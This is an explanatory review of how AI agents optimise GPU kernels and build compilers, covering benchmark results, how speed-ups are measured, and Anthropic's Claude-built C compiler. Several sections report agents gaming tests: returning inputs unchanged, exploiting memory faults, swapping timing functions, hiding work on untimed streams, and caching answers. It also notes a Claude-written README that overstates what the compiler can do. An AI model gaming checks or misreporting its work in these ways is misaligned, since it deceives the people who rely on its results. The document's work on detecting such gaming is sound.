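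**Cursor and NVIDIA.** The 235 problems came from more than 124 open models for text, images, audio and video. The system beat the baseline on 149 of them, including 45 where its code ran more than twice as fast, and failed to beat it on the other 86. NVIDIA also gave each kernel a speed-of-light score, on which 0.5 is the optimised baseline and 1.0 is the theoretical limit of the hardware. The median was 0.56, so half the kernels were at best slightly better than the baseline, which a single agent had already written. Much of the average improvement came from a minority of kernels with large gains.

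The best of the three examples that Lin and colleagues describe in detail is an attention kernel for the model Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.97 and was 84% faster than a human-optimised kernel from the open-source library FlashInfer. When they installed it in SGLang, a program for running language models, the time to the first token improved by 3%. Attention takes up 2% to 5% of prompt-processing time in that setup, so an 84% speed-up should save about 1% to 2% of the total. The rest of the improvement may be noise, or the kernel may do better than its average on the input sizes in that test.

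Matrix multiplication was harder, and the system's kernel reached 86% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. But it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS when one of the matrices had few rows, which is common when a model generates text one token at a time.

Lin and colleagues attribute the room left for improvement partly to a shortage of GPUs. *CompoundingKernel* supports this. Its system found correct kernels for all 235 of the same problems, and on the 209 with a public leaderboard they were 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference baseline. The system ran more than a thousand agents at once, and its search was limited by the number of reliable measurements it could make, not the number of agents. One fix to how it restarted processes increased the evaluation rate by a factor of 3.6. The gap between its 4.40 and Cursor's 1.38 may partly reflect different baselines, since Cursor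 compared its kernels with code that an agent had already optimised.

First place on this benchmark doesn't last long. In August, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) reported in *KernelArc* that their system ranked first on every task they had selected to represent the benchmark's categories. By 11 November, CompoundingKernel led three of the leaderboards, though it had briefly lost first place on one of them four days earlier.

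**AVO** compared its kernel with much stronger baselines, NVIDIA's cuDNN library and FlashAttention-4, which both took months of expert work on Blackwell GPUs. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, could study FlashAttention-4's source code, so it was improving the experts' design more than inventing its own. It tried over 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. With causal attention, the final kernel beat cuDNN by 0.4% to 3.5% and FlashAttention-4 by 5.0% to 10.5%, depending on the sequence length. With non-causal attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, while on shorter ones its differences from both baselines were within measurement noise.

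These tests used the same input sizes that had guided the search, so they could have overstated the kernel's advantage. Chen and colleagues therefore timed it on 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, most of them new. It beat FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them, with an average lead of 3.0% across all 80. Its average lead over cuDNN was 10.0%, rising to more than 20% on very long sequences in batches of four or more. The kernel therefore also performs well on inputs it wasn't tuned for. But the headline figure of 10.5% is the best single result, and 3% is a better estimate of what someone switching from FlashAttention-4 would gain.

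The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. The adapted kernel beat cuDNN by up to 7.0% and FlashAttention-4 by up to 9.3%. Adapting kernels this quickly is probably more useful to a company than the last few percent of performance on the original kernel, because variants like this normally need an expert's time as well.

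**Qwen3.7-Max** optimised a kernel that computes attention between new tokens and a stored history of up to 32,000 entries. The chip hadn't appeared in the model's training, and the model had no hardware documentation or example kernels for it. The model started with the task description, SGLang's existing code and a test script, then made 1,158 tool calls and ran 432 evaluations. It redesigned the kernel several times and was still finding improvements after 30 hours.

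The tenfold speed-up is partly due to a slow baseline. No kernel can beat the hardware limit, so a kernel that can be made ten times as fast was running at a tenth of that limit or less. SGLang's code is in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that can run on different chips, but code that is fast on one chip can be very slow on another. In its announcement of the model, Alibaba calls the baseline the chip manufacturer's official version, which suggests expert code for that chip, but the technical description calls it only SGLang's official Triton implementation. On an NVIDIA H100, where PyTorch already has good kernels, the same model's median speed-up over PyTorch's default mode was 1.98× across 50 benchmark problems.

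The run is better evidence about the model than about the kernel. Four other models had the same task under the same conditions. GLM 5.1 reached 7.3, Kimi K2.6 5.0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3, and the older Qwen3.6-Plus only 1.1, so not every model could optimise for an unfamiliar chip from measurements alone. A session ended when a model made no tool calls for five rounds in a row, so the ranking partly reflects which models kept trying.

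**Kimi K3.** Moonshot also compared K3 with other models, giving each model a separate, identical sandbox and up to 24 hours for four tasks. The tasks involved attention with unusually large heads and two operations from K3's architecture, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Moonshot reports that K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5 and substantially better than Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 5.5. A third party ran Fable 5, whose results may include work by a fallback model. K3 may also have had an advantage on Moonshot's own operations, since an early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's kernel work. Most models took small shortcuts in numerical precision that Moonshot considered acceptable. The ranking is from July, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it doesn't show how any of these kernels would compare with an expert's.

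### Where agents beat expert code

Oliaro and colleagues compared KernelSeek's final kernels with several baselines. On the B200, the kernels were 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 and 1.39 times as fast as the faster of FlashAttention-4 and FlashInfer in each case. Adding cuDNN to the comparison reduced the ratio to 1.07, because cuDNN was the fastest baseline in 92 of 124 cases. On settings like those reported in the FlashAttention papers, KernelSeek's kernel was 8% slower than the best alternative. AVO also had a larger lead over FlashAttention-4 than over cuDNN on the settings it was tuned for. On the operations that experts have worked on hardest, agents in 2026 are roughly level with the best human code, a few percent ahead in some cases and behind in others.

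Whether an agent can beat expert code seems to depend more on how close that code is to the hardware limit than on who wrote it. *KernelShift* (2026) tested agents on kernels for an Arm CPU rather than a GPU, but the principle is the same. In three of four groups of kernels, Claude Opus 4.8 produced code 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast as the experts' code, some of which reached only 7% to 8% of the hardware limit. The fourth group came from KleidiAI, Arm's own library, which reached 43% of the limit, and no agent beat it. Claude's kernels in this group ran about 20 times as fast as the plain code it started from, but at only 70% of the speed of the experts' code. The exact figure is uncertain because the group had only six kernels, but the result shows that code can be much faster than an unoptimised version and still be slower than expert code.

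Agents can also write a kernel for exactly the input sizes that one model uses, an advantage that has little to do with skill. A library has to work for everyone, so its developers tune it for common sizes and accept some loss on others. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* describes a system built around specialisation, on the grounds that if kernels take little effort to write, models of very different sizes have no reason to share one. Cursor's matrix multiplication kernel was likewise specialised for the exact sizes in its problem. Human experts could do the same, but a company would rarely pay them to do it for hundreds of cases. Users benefit if their workload stays the same, but a specialised kernel may run slower or fail when the sizes change.

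The largest speedups over expert libraries tend to be on newer or less common operations. AVO's kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a recent alternative to standard attention, was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in the open-source library Flash Linear Attention. Given 24 hours on each of three other operations, AVO produced kernels 1.10 to 1.60 times as fast as the reference kernels. In a shorter test on an H100, with about 11 hours per task, its kernels were faster than the reference in 60.4% of cases for one kind of attention but only 10.5% for another.

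Two results from outside the usual AI kernels on NVIDIA GPUs are consistent with this. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) had Codex and Claude Code rewrite a search routine for tracking particles in physics experiments. The new version was 1.6 times as fast as the original, even including the time to copy data to and from the GPU, and reproduced its results exactly. In *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, Voss (2026) reports an average speed-up of 2.32x over human-written code for eight production kernels on Google's own AI chips. Human-written code may or may not be carefully optimised, and a speed-up this large suggests that this code had plenty of room for improvement.

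Many other published speed-ups are measured against PyTorch, which can be a weak or a strong baseline depending on the operation. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as a separate kernel, so an agent can often beat it by fusing a few of them. But for a large matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls NVIDIA's optimised library, so the agent has to compete with expert-written code. Che and Peng's system, which used GPT-5.4, had both kinds of result on an A100 GPU. Its kernels were 5.7 to 6.7 times as fast as PyTorch on an unusual grouped convolution and about 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast on a normalisation step. On a large matrix multiplication followed by two cheap operations, where fusion should have helped, they reached only 76% to 94% of PyTorch's speed.

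## Measuring a kernel's speed and catching false gains

A speed-up is one measured time divided by another, and it can be wrong even if the baseline is strong. The new kernel may do less work than the old one, the timer may miss part of the work, or the test may favour whichever version runs second. Agents make such errors more likely, because an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep any version that benefits from a fault in the test, whether or not the agent understands the fault.

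### Comparing the outputs

The comparison with the reference should use inputs that the agent hasn't seen. *AI Kernel Generation* (Serrino, 2025) describes a case at the company Gimlet Labs in which the test inputs were too narrow. The task was to limit numbers to the range from -1 to 1, but every test input was already in that range. The agent noticed this, wrote a comment saying the operation was unnecessary and returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speed-up of 71,000 times. Gimlet excluded the result. Serrino points out that the shortcut would be fine in an application that guarantees inputs in that range, but here only the test examples were known to fall within it.

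The inputs should therefore cover whatever the kernel's users might send it, including extreme values and awkward sizes. A kernel written for one size can still be useful, but its claimed speed-up holds only for that size. *SpecBench* (2026), which includes 43 kernel tasks, keeps some tests private and counts a change as gaming if it improves the public score but not the private one. This rule avoids guessing at the agent's intentions, but it also counts honest tuning as gaming when the gains don't carry over to new inputs.

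Rounding depends on the order of the operations, so two correct kernels can give slightly different outputs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for new AI chips, therefore sets a separate tolerance for these differences on each chip. A tolerance that is too strict rejects good kernels, while one that is too loose can pass a kernel that gets its speed from less precise arithmetic.

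A tolerance is easiest to defend if it comes from a measurement. In *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) set tolerances this way for most of the 235 problems that Cursor's system worked on. They ran each reference repeatedly on random inputs, found how much absolute error they had to allow, and added a 25% margin.

### Timing the kernel

The CPU starts a GPU kernel and carries on without waiting for it to finish. A timer that stops when the CPU moves on might record 5 microseconds for a kernel that runs for a millisecond, which would look like a 200-fold speed-up. To avoid this, the test has to wait for the GPU to finish or use time stamps that the GPU records itself. Those time stamps can still miss work in other GPU queues, called streams, so the test also has to forbid extra streams or wait for all of them.

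Inputs that are too small cause a similar error, since the test then mostly measures how long the kernel takes to start. The first few runs are unusually slow and shouldn't count. SOL-ExecBench does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed ones, repeats this three times and takes the average. It also fixes the GPU's clock speed, which otherwise varies.

If the original kernel runs first, it may leave data in the GPU's cache, and the new kernel will then seem faster because the data is already there. SOL-ExecBench prevents this by overwriting the cache before every timed run and copying the inputs to new addresses.

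Leftover data can also make a wrong kernel look correct. If a kernel allocates memory without clearing it, it may get the block where the reference has just stored the right answers, and it can then pass without writing anything. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference's output allocated until the comparison is over, so the new kernel can't get that block.

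Noise becomes a larger problem when an agent tries many versions. Suppose 300 kernels are equally fast and each timing has a random error of about 2%. The kernel with the fastest timing will typically look almost 6% faster than it is. Timing that kernel again, separately from the search, removes this bias. This retiming matters most when the gain over expert code is only a few percent.

### The baseline and the hardware limit

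With a weak baseline, an agent gets credit for improvements that were already available. Serrino describes an agent that doubled the speed of an image model just by replacing its attention code with an optimised version that comes with PyTorch. The user still gets a faster model, but the result isn't evidence that the agent can write a fast kernel.

PyTorch also has its own compiler, which fuses operations automatically. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a study of an optimisation system built at Red Hat, found that the compiler alone made three groups of test problems run 1.22, 1.56 and 1.43 times as fast as in PyTorch's default mode. A speed-up over the default mode may therefore be no larger than what a user gets by turning on the compiler. For an operation with an expert library, the fastest library kernel is the right baseline.

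The last check compares the measured time with the minimum time from the roofline model. The addition kernel in the earlier example needs at least 1.25 ms, so a measured time of 0.4 ms must be wrong. SOL-ExecBench computes this minimum for every problem, and Lin and colleagues treat any faster result as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the minimum. The minimum can be wrong because the tool that derives it uses only the sizes of the inputs. A kernel could legitimately beat it by exploiting a pattern in the values, such as many repeated numbers.

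This check catches only extreme errors. If the addition kernel takes 2 ms and a faulty timer shows 1.4 ms, the check misses the error because 1.4 ms is still slower than the limit.

The limit also shows how much room for improvement remains. In NVIDIA's tests, there was almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. The speed-of-light score accounts for this:

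$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T_k - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})}$$

$T_b$ is the baseline's time and $T_k$ is the new kernel's. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. Cursor's median score of 0.56 means the median kernel closed only about 21% of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

### KernelBench and METR's revision

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of 270 tasks, has many faults, though it looks reasonable. In each task, an AI model gets PyTorch code and has to write a faster version with the same outputs. The tasks cover 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2), 50 complete models (level 3) and 20 larger models (level 4).

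In February 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a revision of KernelBench that removed 45 of the 250 tasks in the first three levels. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* explains that in some of these tasks, every output was between -0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench accepted an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. In others, the outputs barely changed with the inputs, so a model could store the answer and return it each time. In one kind of task, the kernel had to compute the average of a softmax's outputs. These always add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many there are.

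METR left out the fourth level because those tasks loaded their models from an outside library, and an agent would have had to search the library's code first. It added a fifth level of 14 tasks based on newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3. It also threw out 17 solutions that it couldn't time reliably because they used extra streams, and one suspiciously fast solution that had probably read the reference's answer from memory.

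The measured speed-ups rose despite the stricter tests. The best solutions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 averaged 1.81 times the speed of the original code, compared with 1.05 in the original KernelBench results. Adding the newer o3-mini raised the average to 2.01. METR attributes the difference from the original results mainly to a better harness, which ran up to 300 attempts per problem.

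METR's average is biased upward because METR counted the speed-up as 1 when every attempt at a task was slower than the original code. This is fair if users would keep the old code. METR also noted that the baselines were simple PyTorch code, the input sizes were fixed and there was no comparison with human engineers. It judged that its agents couldn't write kernels as sophisticated as FlashAttention-2. That was true of the models of early 2025, but it no longer holds after results such as AVO's.

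### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer system. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of kernels "as high as 10—100x faster" than PyTorch's. It also reports that an outside reader examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the test code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

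Other readers ran the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code. He said the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think. Sakana confirmed the memory exploit in a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company also said the system had found other exploits, and it apologised and promised a revised paper.

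In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known loopholes, so more than three quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

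The remaining gain suggests that the system could do useful work, but the original figures could not show how much. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and initial values. Their kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's default mode on this benchmark.

Outsiders could find these faults because they had the kernels. Researchers can still use Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels if they check it first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, a reviewing model checked the fastest kernel that Sakana had listed as correct. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the model rejected it and checked the next fastest.

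### What current tests catch

Agents still find loopholes. When NVIDIA ran its own optimisation agents on SOL-ExecBench, the checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| What the code did | Rejected | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task required, then converted the result back | 259 | Stricter tolerances |
| Replaced the timing functions with its own | 134 | Checking that the functions haven't changed |
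| Moved work to a stream that the timer didn't cover | 100 | No extra streams |
| Stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 | New copies of the inputs at new addresses |
| Other methods | 29 | Random inputs, counting active threads, code review by a model |

One rejected kernel used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them. The recording pass did the calculation and stored the correct answer, but the replays did nothing and finished almost instantly. A programmer could produce the same false speed-up by accident.

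The 14.5% covers only what the checks caught, and some of those rejections may have been mistaken, since a language model reviewing code can be wrong. The ban on extra streams also rules out some legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues accept this because heavy language-model kernels rarely benefit from extra streams. They also have a person review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

**Separating the agent from the timer.** *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AMD benchmark that keeps all measurement outside the agent. After the agent edits the kernel, a common evaluator compiles it, checks its outputs on several input sizes and times it. This stops agents from choosing a flattering way to time their kernels. That is especially important because the benchmark awards 100 points for each multiple of the baseline's speed, so a false 50-fold speed-up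 would earn 5,000 points, compared with 150 for a real 1.5-fold speed-up.

The separation isn't complete, because the framework copies the test script into the agent's workspace, where the agent can read the input sizes. These sizes are also small in Younesian and colleagues' example, a normalisation kernel. The largest input has about two million numbers and takes up 4 MB. AMD's MI300X can move 5.3 TB/s, so reading the input and writing the output needs less than 2 microseconds, and starting the kernel could easily take up most of the measured time. Adding larger sizes that the agent can't see would address both problems.

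*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside the full software framework that would use it, and runs the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

That rule addresses a kind of gaming in which both the outputs and the times are correct. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that the model used during training to avoid writing a useful kernel, such as calling the existing PyTorch operation or running its own kernel and ignoring the result. A user might not mind, but rewarding these tricks in training teaches the model nothing about kernels. *Dr. Kernel* describes a related problem, "lazy optimization", in which models settle for trivially correct code that is hardly any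 faster.

**Checking precision.** Red Hat's system uses a 64-bit calculation to settle disagreements. It first compares the outputs of the new model and the original number by number. If they differ too much, it recalculates the answer in 64-bit arithmetic, which has much smaller rounding errors, and measures how far each version is from that. In most cases it accepts the new version if

$$d_{\text{new}} \le 10\,d_{\text{old}} \quad\text{or}\quad d_{\text{new}} \le \max(0.005,\ 0.001a)$$

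where $d_{\text{new}}$ and $d_{\text{old}}$ are the largest errors of the two versions and $a$ is the original's largest output. The idea is sound, because the original also rounds and the new version may even be more accurate. But the check gives a second chance to kernels that failed the first comparison, so it makes the test more lenient. If the largest output is 100, the second condition allows an error of 0.1 anywhere. The first comparison allows about 0.01 for a value of 100 and 0.0001 for a value near zero.

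Much of the system's reported gain depends on whether a user accepts lower-precision arithmetic. On the first three levels of KernelBench, its code was on average 1.40, 1.15 and 1.07 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler. In 17 of the 70 problems where it found an improvement, the new code used, or may have used, lower precision for matrix products. Counting those 17 as no gain reduces the averages to 1.14, 1.07 and 1.04. The prompts may have contributed, since the coding model's prompt sometimes recommended this shortcut, although the planning model's prompt warned against it.

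Lower precision is often reasonable, and Moonshot accepted small shortcuts of this kind when it compared Kimi K3 with other models. But the original code would usually run faster at lower precision too, so a fair test gives both versions the same precision or reports the gain from lower precision separately.

**Using a model as a monitor.** Alibaba Cloud had another model, GPT-5.4, check Qwen3.7-Max's KernelBench results for signs of gaming. Alibaba Cloud also reports that Qwen3.7-Max flagged 1,618 cases of gaming during training, such as attempts to find the answers on GitHub. Those cases came from general software tasks, so they don't show how often the model games kernel tests.

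The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* adds that the monitor checked 13,952 training attempts in 86 hours, so it flagged about one case for every nine attempts. The number of flagged cases rose as the monitor added 13 new detection rules. The earlier rules had evidently missed some cases, and the final set probably misses some too.

### From one kernel to a whole system

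A real speed-up can still make little difference to the program that uses the kernel. If the kernel accounts for a fraction $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole program:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

For Cursor's attention kernel, $s$ is 1.84 and $f$ is between 0.02 and 0.05. The formula gives a total speed-up of 1.009 to 1.023, which saves 0.9% to 2.3% of the time, less than the 3% that Lin and colleagues measured. If the old kernel took 2% of the total time, even an infinitely fast replacement could save only 2%. If it took 5%, the replacement would have to be about 2.5 times as fast to save 3%.

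Noise, favourable input sizes and rounding could all contribute to the gap. A true improvement of 2.5% rounds to 3% but is barely above the prediction. Cursor gives a single figure without a range. Attention also takes a larger share of the time for long prompts, because its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. The kernel that Cursor replaced in SGLang may have been slower than the FlashInfer baseline, or may have needed more preparation on the CPU. If the test sent many requests at once, processing each one faster could also shorten the wait for those behind it. In a simple queueing model where the server is busy half the time, cutting the processing time by 1.5% cuts the total time per request, including queueing, by about 3%.

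Profiling the server many times with each kernel, on the same prompts, would show which explanation is right. Either way, the 3% gain applies only to the wait for the first token. This kernel processes the prompt and doesn't speed up the rest of the answer, so the percentage gain over a long reply is smaller.

Many gains disappear at this stage. Poddar and colleagues have results for individual kernels in 126 of their 250 problems. In 37 of these, at least one kernel was more than 3% faster by itself, but the finished model was no more than 3% faster than the baseline. In 16 cases, the system fell back to the compiler's version because its own was too slow. In one problem, a kernel was 30.75 times as fast in isolation, but the whole model ran at 0.994 times its original speed with it.

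That kernel may have accounted for very little of the running time, or its isolated baseline may have been unusually slow. The system can also lose a real gain when it puts the model back together. One of its two assembly methods discards the settings that tuning selected. The other saves optimised kernels under names cut to 30 characters but looks for names of up to 60, and if it finds no match, it uses the unoptimised code without warning. Poddar and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Timing the complete model before and after the change would reveal any such loss.

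## Building a compiler from scratch: the procedure and the results

A GPU kernel does one job, and an agent can rewrite and test it many times an hour, whereas a compiler is a chain of programs that has to work from end to end. When a developer announces that a model built a compiler, the model may have built the whole chain or only part of it.

### One line of C, from text to program

Take the line `return price * 8 + fee;` from a C function that receives two whole numbers. It goes through six stages:

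1. The parser reads the text, checks the grammar and builds a tree. The addition is at the top, with `fee` on one branch and `price * 8` on the other, so the tree records that the multiplication comes first.
2. The compiler rewrites the tree as a list of small steps, such as `t1 = price * 8` and `t2 = t1 + fee`. This is the intermediate representation (IR), which belongs neither to C nor to any particular processor. Many compilers use a form called static single assignment (SSA), in which each name gets a value only once. That makes it easy to trace where a value came from.
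3. The optimiser improves the IR. Here it can replace the multiplication by 8 with a shift of three binary places, which is cheaper.
4. The back end picks instructions for a particular processor. On a 64-bit x86 chip, the single instruction `lea eax, [rsi + rdi*8]` does both the shift and the addition.
5. The assembler turns that text into machine code, in this case the three bytes 8D 04 FE, and stores it in an object file.
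6. The linker joins all the object files into one program. If the line had called a function in another file, the linker would fill in that function's address.

*Assembling a Complete Toolchain*, from the manual for the widely used C compiler Clang, describes much the same sequence and gives options for stopping after individual stages to inspect the result. The optimiser is the only stage that can be skipped. Without optimisation, GCC typically uses about six instructions for this line because it stores both numbers in memory and reads them back, so the program gives the same answer but runs more slowly.

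### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini published his account of the C compiler project on 5 February 2026. He had asked for a dependency-free optimising compiler that would be compatible with GCC, compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. He specified a few design points, including an IR in SSA form, and left the rest to the model.

The 16 agents ran Claude Opus 4.6. Over nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, they read 2 billion tokens and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. They wrote about 1,400 tokens for each line in the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps 10 or 20 tokens, so nearly all the output must have been reasoning, commands and code that later sessions replaced.

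The compiler depends only on Rust's standard library. Carlini reports that it can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source project, such as SQLite, Redis or Lua. The Linux kernel couldn't be divided up this way because its thousands of files form one program, and a serious fault in any of them can stop it from booting. All 16 agents therefore kept running into the same bug and getting in one another's way.

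### Finding the faulty file

Carlini got the agents working separately again by using GCC as a reference. Compilers translate C one file at a time, and the linker can join object files from different compilers if they follow the same conventions, so a kernel can be compiled partly with GCC and partly with Claude's compiler. If GCC's files are reliable, any fault must come from the files Claude's compiler produced.

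Suppose a program has eight files. It works when GCC compiles all of them and crashes when Claude's compiler does. Three more builds are enough to find a single bad file:

| Build | Claude's compiler | GCC | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files 1–4 | Files 5–8 | Works | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | Files 5 and 6 | The other six | Crashes | 5, 6 |
| 3 | File 5 | The other seven | Works | 6 |

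The agent has now traced the error to its compiler's translation of file 6, which it can compare with GCC's. Each build halves the number of files left to check, so 4,096 files would take only 12 builds.

Carlini's test harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of the kernel, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files from Claude's compiler. If it broke, the next build could compile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. The random selection allowed the agents to work in parallel. Suppose Claude's compiler mistranslates 40 of 4,000 files. An agent that tests it on 100 random files will get one bad file on average, and another agent will probably get a different one.

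Some faults remained even after every file worked by itself. Carlini then used delta debugging, which systematically shrinks a failing case, to find pairs of files that failed only in combination. Suppose files 2 and 7 are such a pair. Files 1–4 work when compiled with Claude's compiler, and so do files 5–8, but all eight together crash. The agent can keep files 1–4 on Claude's compiler while it narrows the second group down to file 7, then keep file 7 on it while it narrows the first group down to file 2. Such a pair could arise if the code the compiler generates uses too much memory for temporary values. A function in file 2 might stay within the kernel's small memory limit unless it calls a function in file 7 that also uses too much.

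This method needs an existing compiler that can do the whole job. C has several, but an agent writing the first compiler for a new programming language would have to find faults some other way.

### What the compiler couldn't do

Carlini lists five limitations:

- An x86 processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux includes a small piece of code for it. Claude's compiler could produce this code only by adding prefix bytes to its instructions. The result took up more than 60 KB, while Linux allows 32 KB, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. The ARM and RISC-V versions don't need it.
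- The compiler had no assembler and linker of its own that worked reliably. The agents had started on both, but they were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- It builds many projects but not all of them, so it can't simply take GCC's place.
- Its output is slow. With every optimisation turned on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation turned off.
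- The Rust code is reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

The slow output is probably the most serious of these problems for anyone who wants to use the compiler. GCC's optimisations often make a program at least twice as fast, and programs built with Claude's compiler run slower than those GCC produces with its optimisations turned off. The agent assigned to make the output more efficient evidently made little progress.

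The agents kept working on the compiler after the announcement. The README of the published repository, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, describes a version that uses its own assembler and linker by default. According to the README, PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests when built this way, and more than 150 other projects also build. GCC is still an option for assembling, linking and the 16-bit boot code.

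But Claude wrote the README too, except for one paragraph in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims and advises against using the code. The README says that the compiler "works as a drop-in GCC replacement", which Carlini had denied. Limitations listed in the same README also make this claim doubtful. The compiler silently ignores options it doesn't recognise, and all its optimisation levels do the same thing. It accepts C's `_Atomic` marker, which protects a value that several threads change at once, but then treats the value as an ordinary one. A program that relies on this protection would compile without an error or warning and might fail only occasionally, when two threads access the value at the same time.

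Outside reviewers have looked at the code as well. Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, was generally impressed, as Willison (2026) notes.

### Earlier models and later attempts

Carlini had given the same job to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could build Linux. Carlini gives no scores for the earlier attempts and doesn't say how much the harness changed between them, so some of the progress may be due to better tests. The GCC comparison clearly mattered, since the agents were stuck on the kernel without it. Even so, this is a large improvement within a single series of models.

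Others have since had agents write compilers, usually with a smaller goal. Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5-Pro completed a compiler project from a Peking University course in 4.3 hours, using 672 tool calls. Xiaomi says the project usually takes a student several weeks. The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus with hours-long autonomous coding* reports that 59% of the tests passed the first time the code compiled, and that the finished version passed all 233 hidden tests. A course project has a clear specification and a known solution of manageable size, so completing one is much weaker evidence than producing a working C compiler.

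*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a project closer to Carlini's. The project's agents wrote jcc, a C compiler in Rust, over 123.4 hours. They could delegate work to further agents, up to five levels deep, and the run archived 1,019 agent episodes. The specification required jcc to work with LLVM's tools but prohibited the agents from translating or linking LLVM's source code. The compiler passed all 220 cases in a public suite of small C programs and 32 of 36 LLVM cases. The other four involved GNU extensions to standard C and were covered by the project's documented policy on such extensions. The Linux kernel uses many of these extensions, so the results provide little evidence about whether jcc could build it.

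The jcc run also shows why line count is a poor measure of progress on such a project. After 69 hours, an agent accidentally added a 74,107-line file of compiler output to the repository.

In November, *TinyMonOS* (2026) presented an operating system written entirely by AI and built with a compiler that AI had also written.

Another approach is to have the agent prove that its compiler is correct. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote optimisations for a compiler called Axon in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The study compares two kinds of guarantee. A verified optimisation has a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program. In credible compilation, the optimiser produces a certificate each time it runs, and a checker that has itself been proved correct accepts or rejects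 that result. The agent wrote all the optimisations, proofs and certificate generators. The researchers typically wrote only the first prompt for each optimisation, and the agent wrote the prompts for its later sessions.

Proofs like these could cover the programs that a test suite misses. But Axon compiles a fairly small language, and *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), a later study of the same compiler, warns that its findings may not carry over to larger languages. C is much larger, and its rules have many special cases.

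### Kimi K3's MiniTriton

Triton lets programmers write GPU kernels in terms of tiles, or blocks of numbers. The programmer says what should happen to each tile, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among the GPU's threads. Kimi K3 wrote MiniTriton, a small compiler of the same kind.

According to Kimi, the compiler has a front end for its own kernel language, an intermediate representation (IR) whose operations work on tiles, optimisation passes, a code generator and a runtime to launch the kernels. The IR is a layer over MLIR, an existing compiler framework. The code generator produces PTX, NVIDIA's assembly-like language for GPUs, which NVIDIA's software then translates into machine code for a particular chip.

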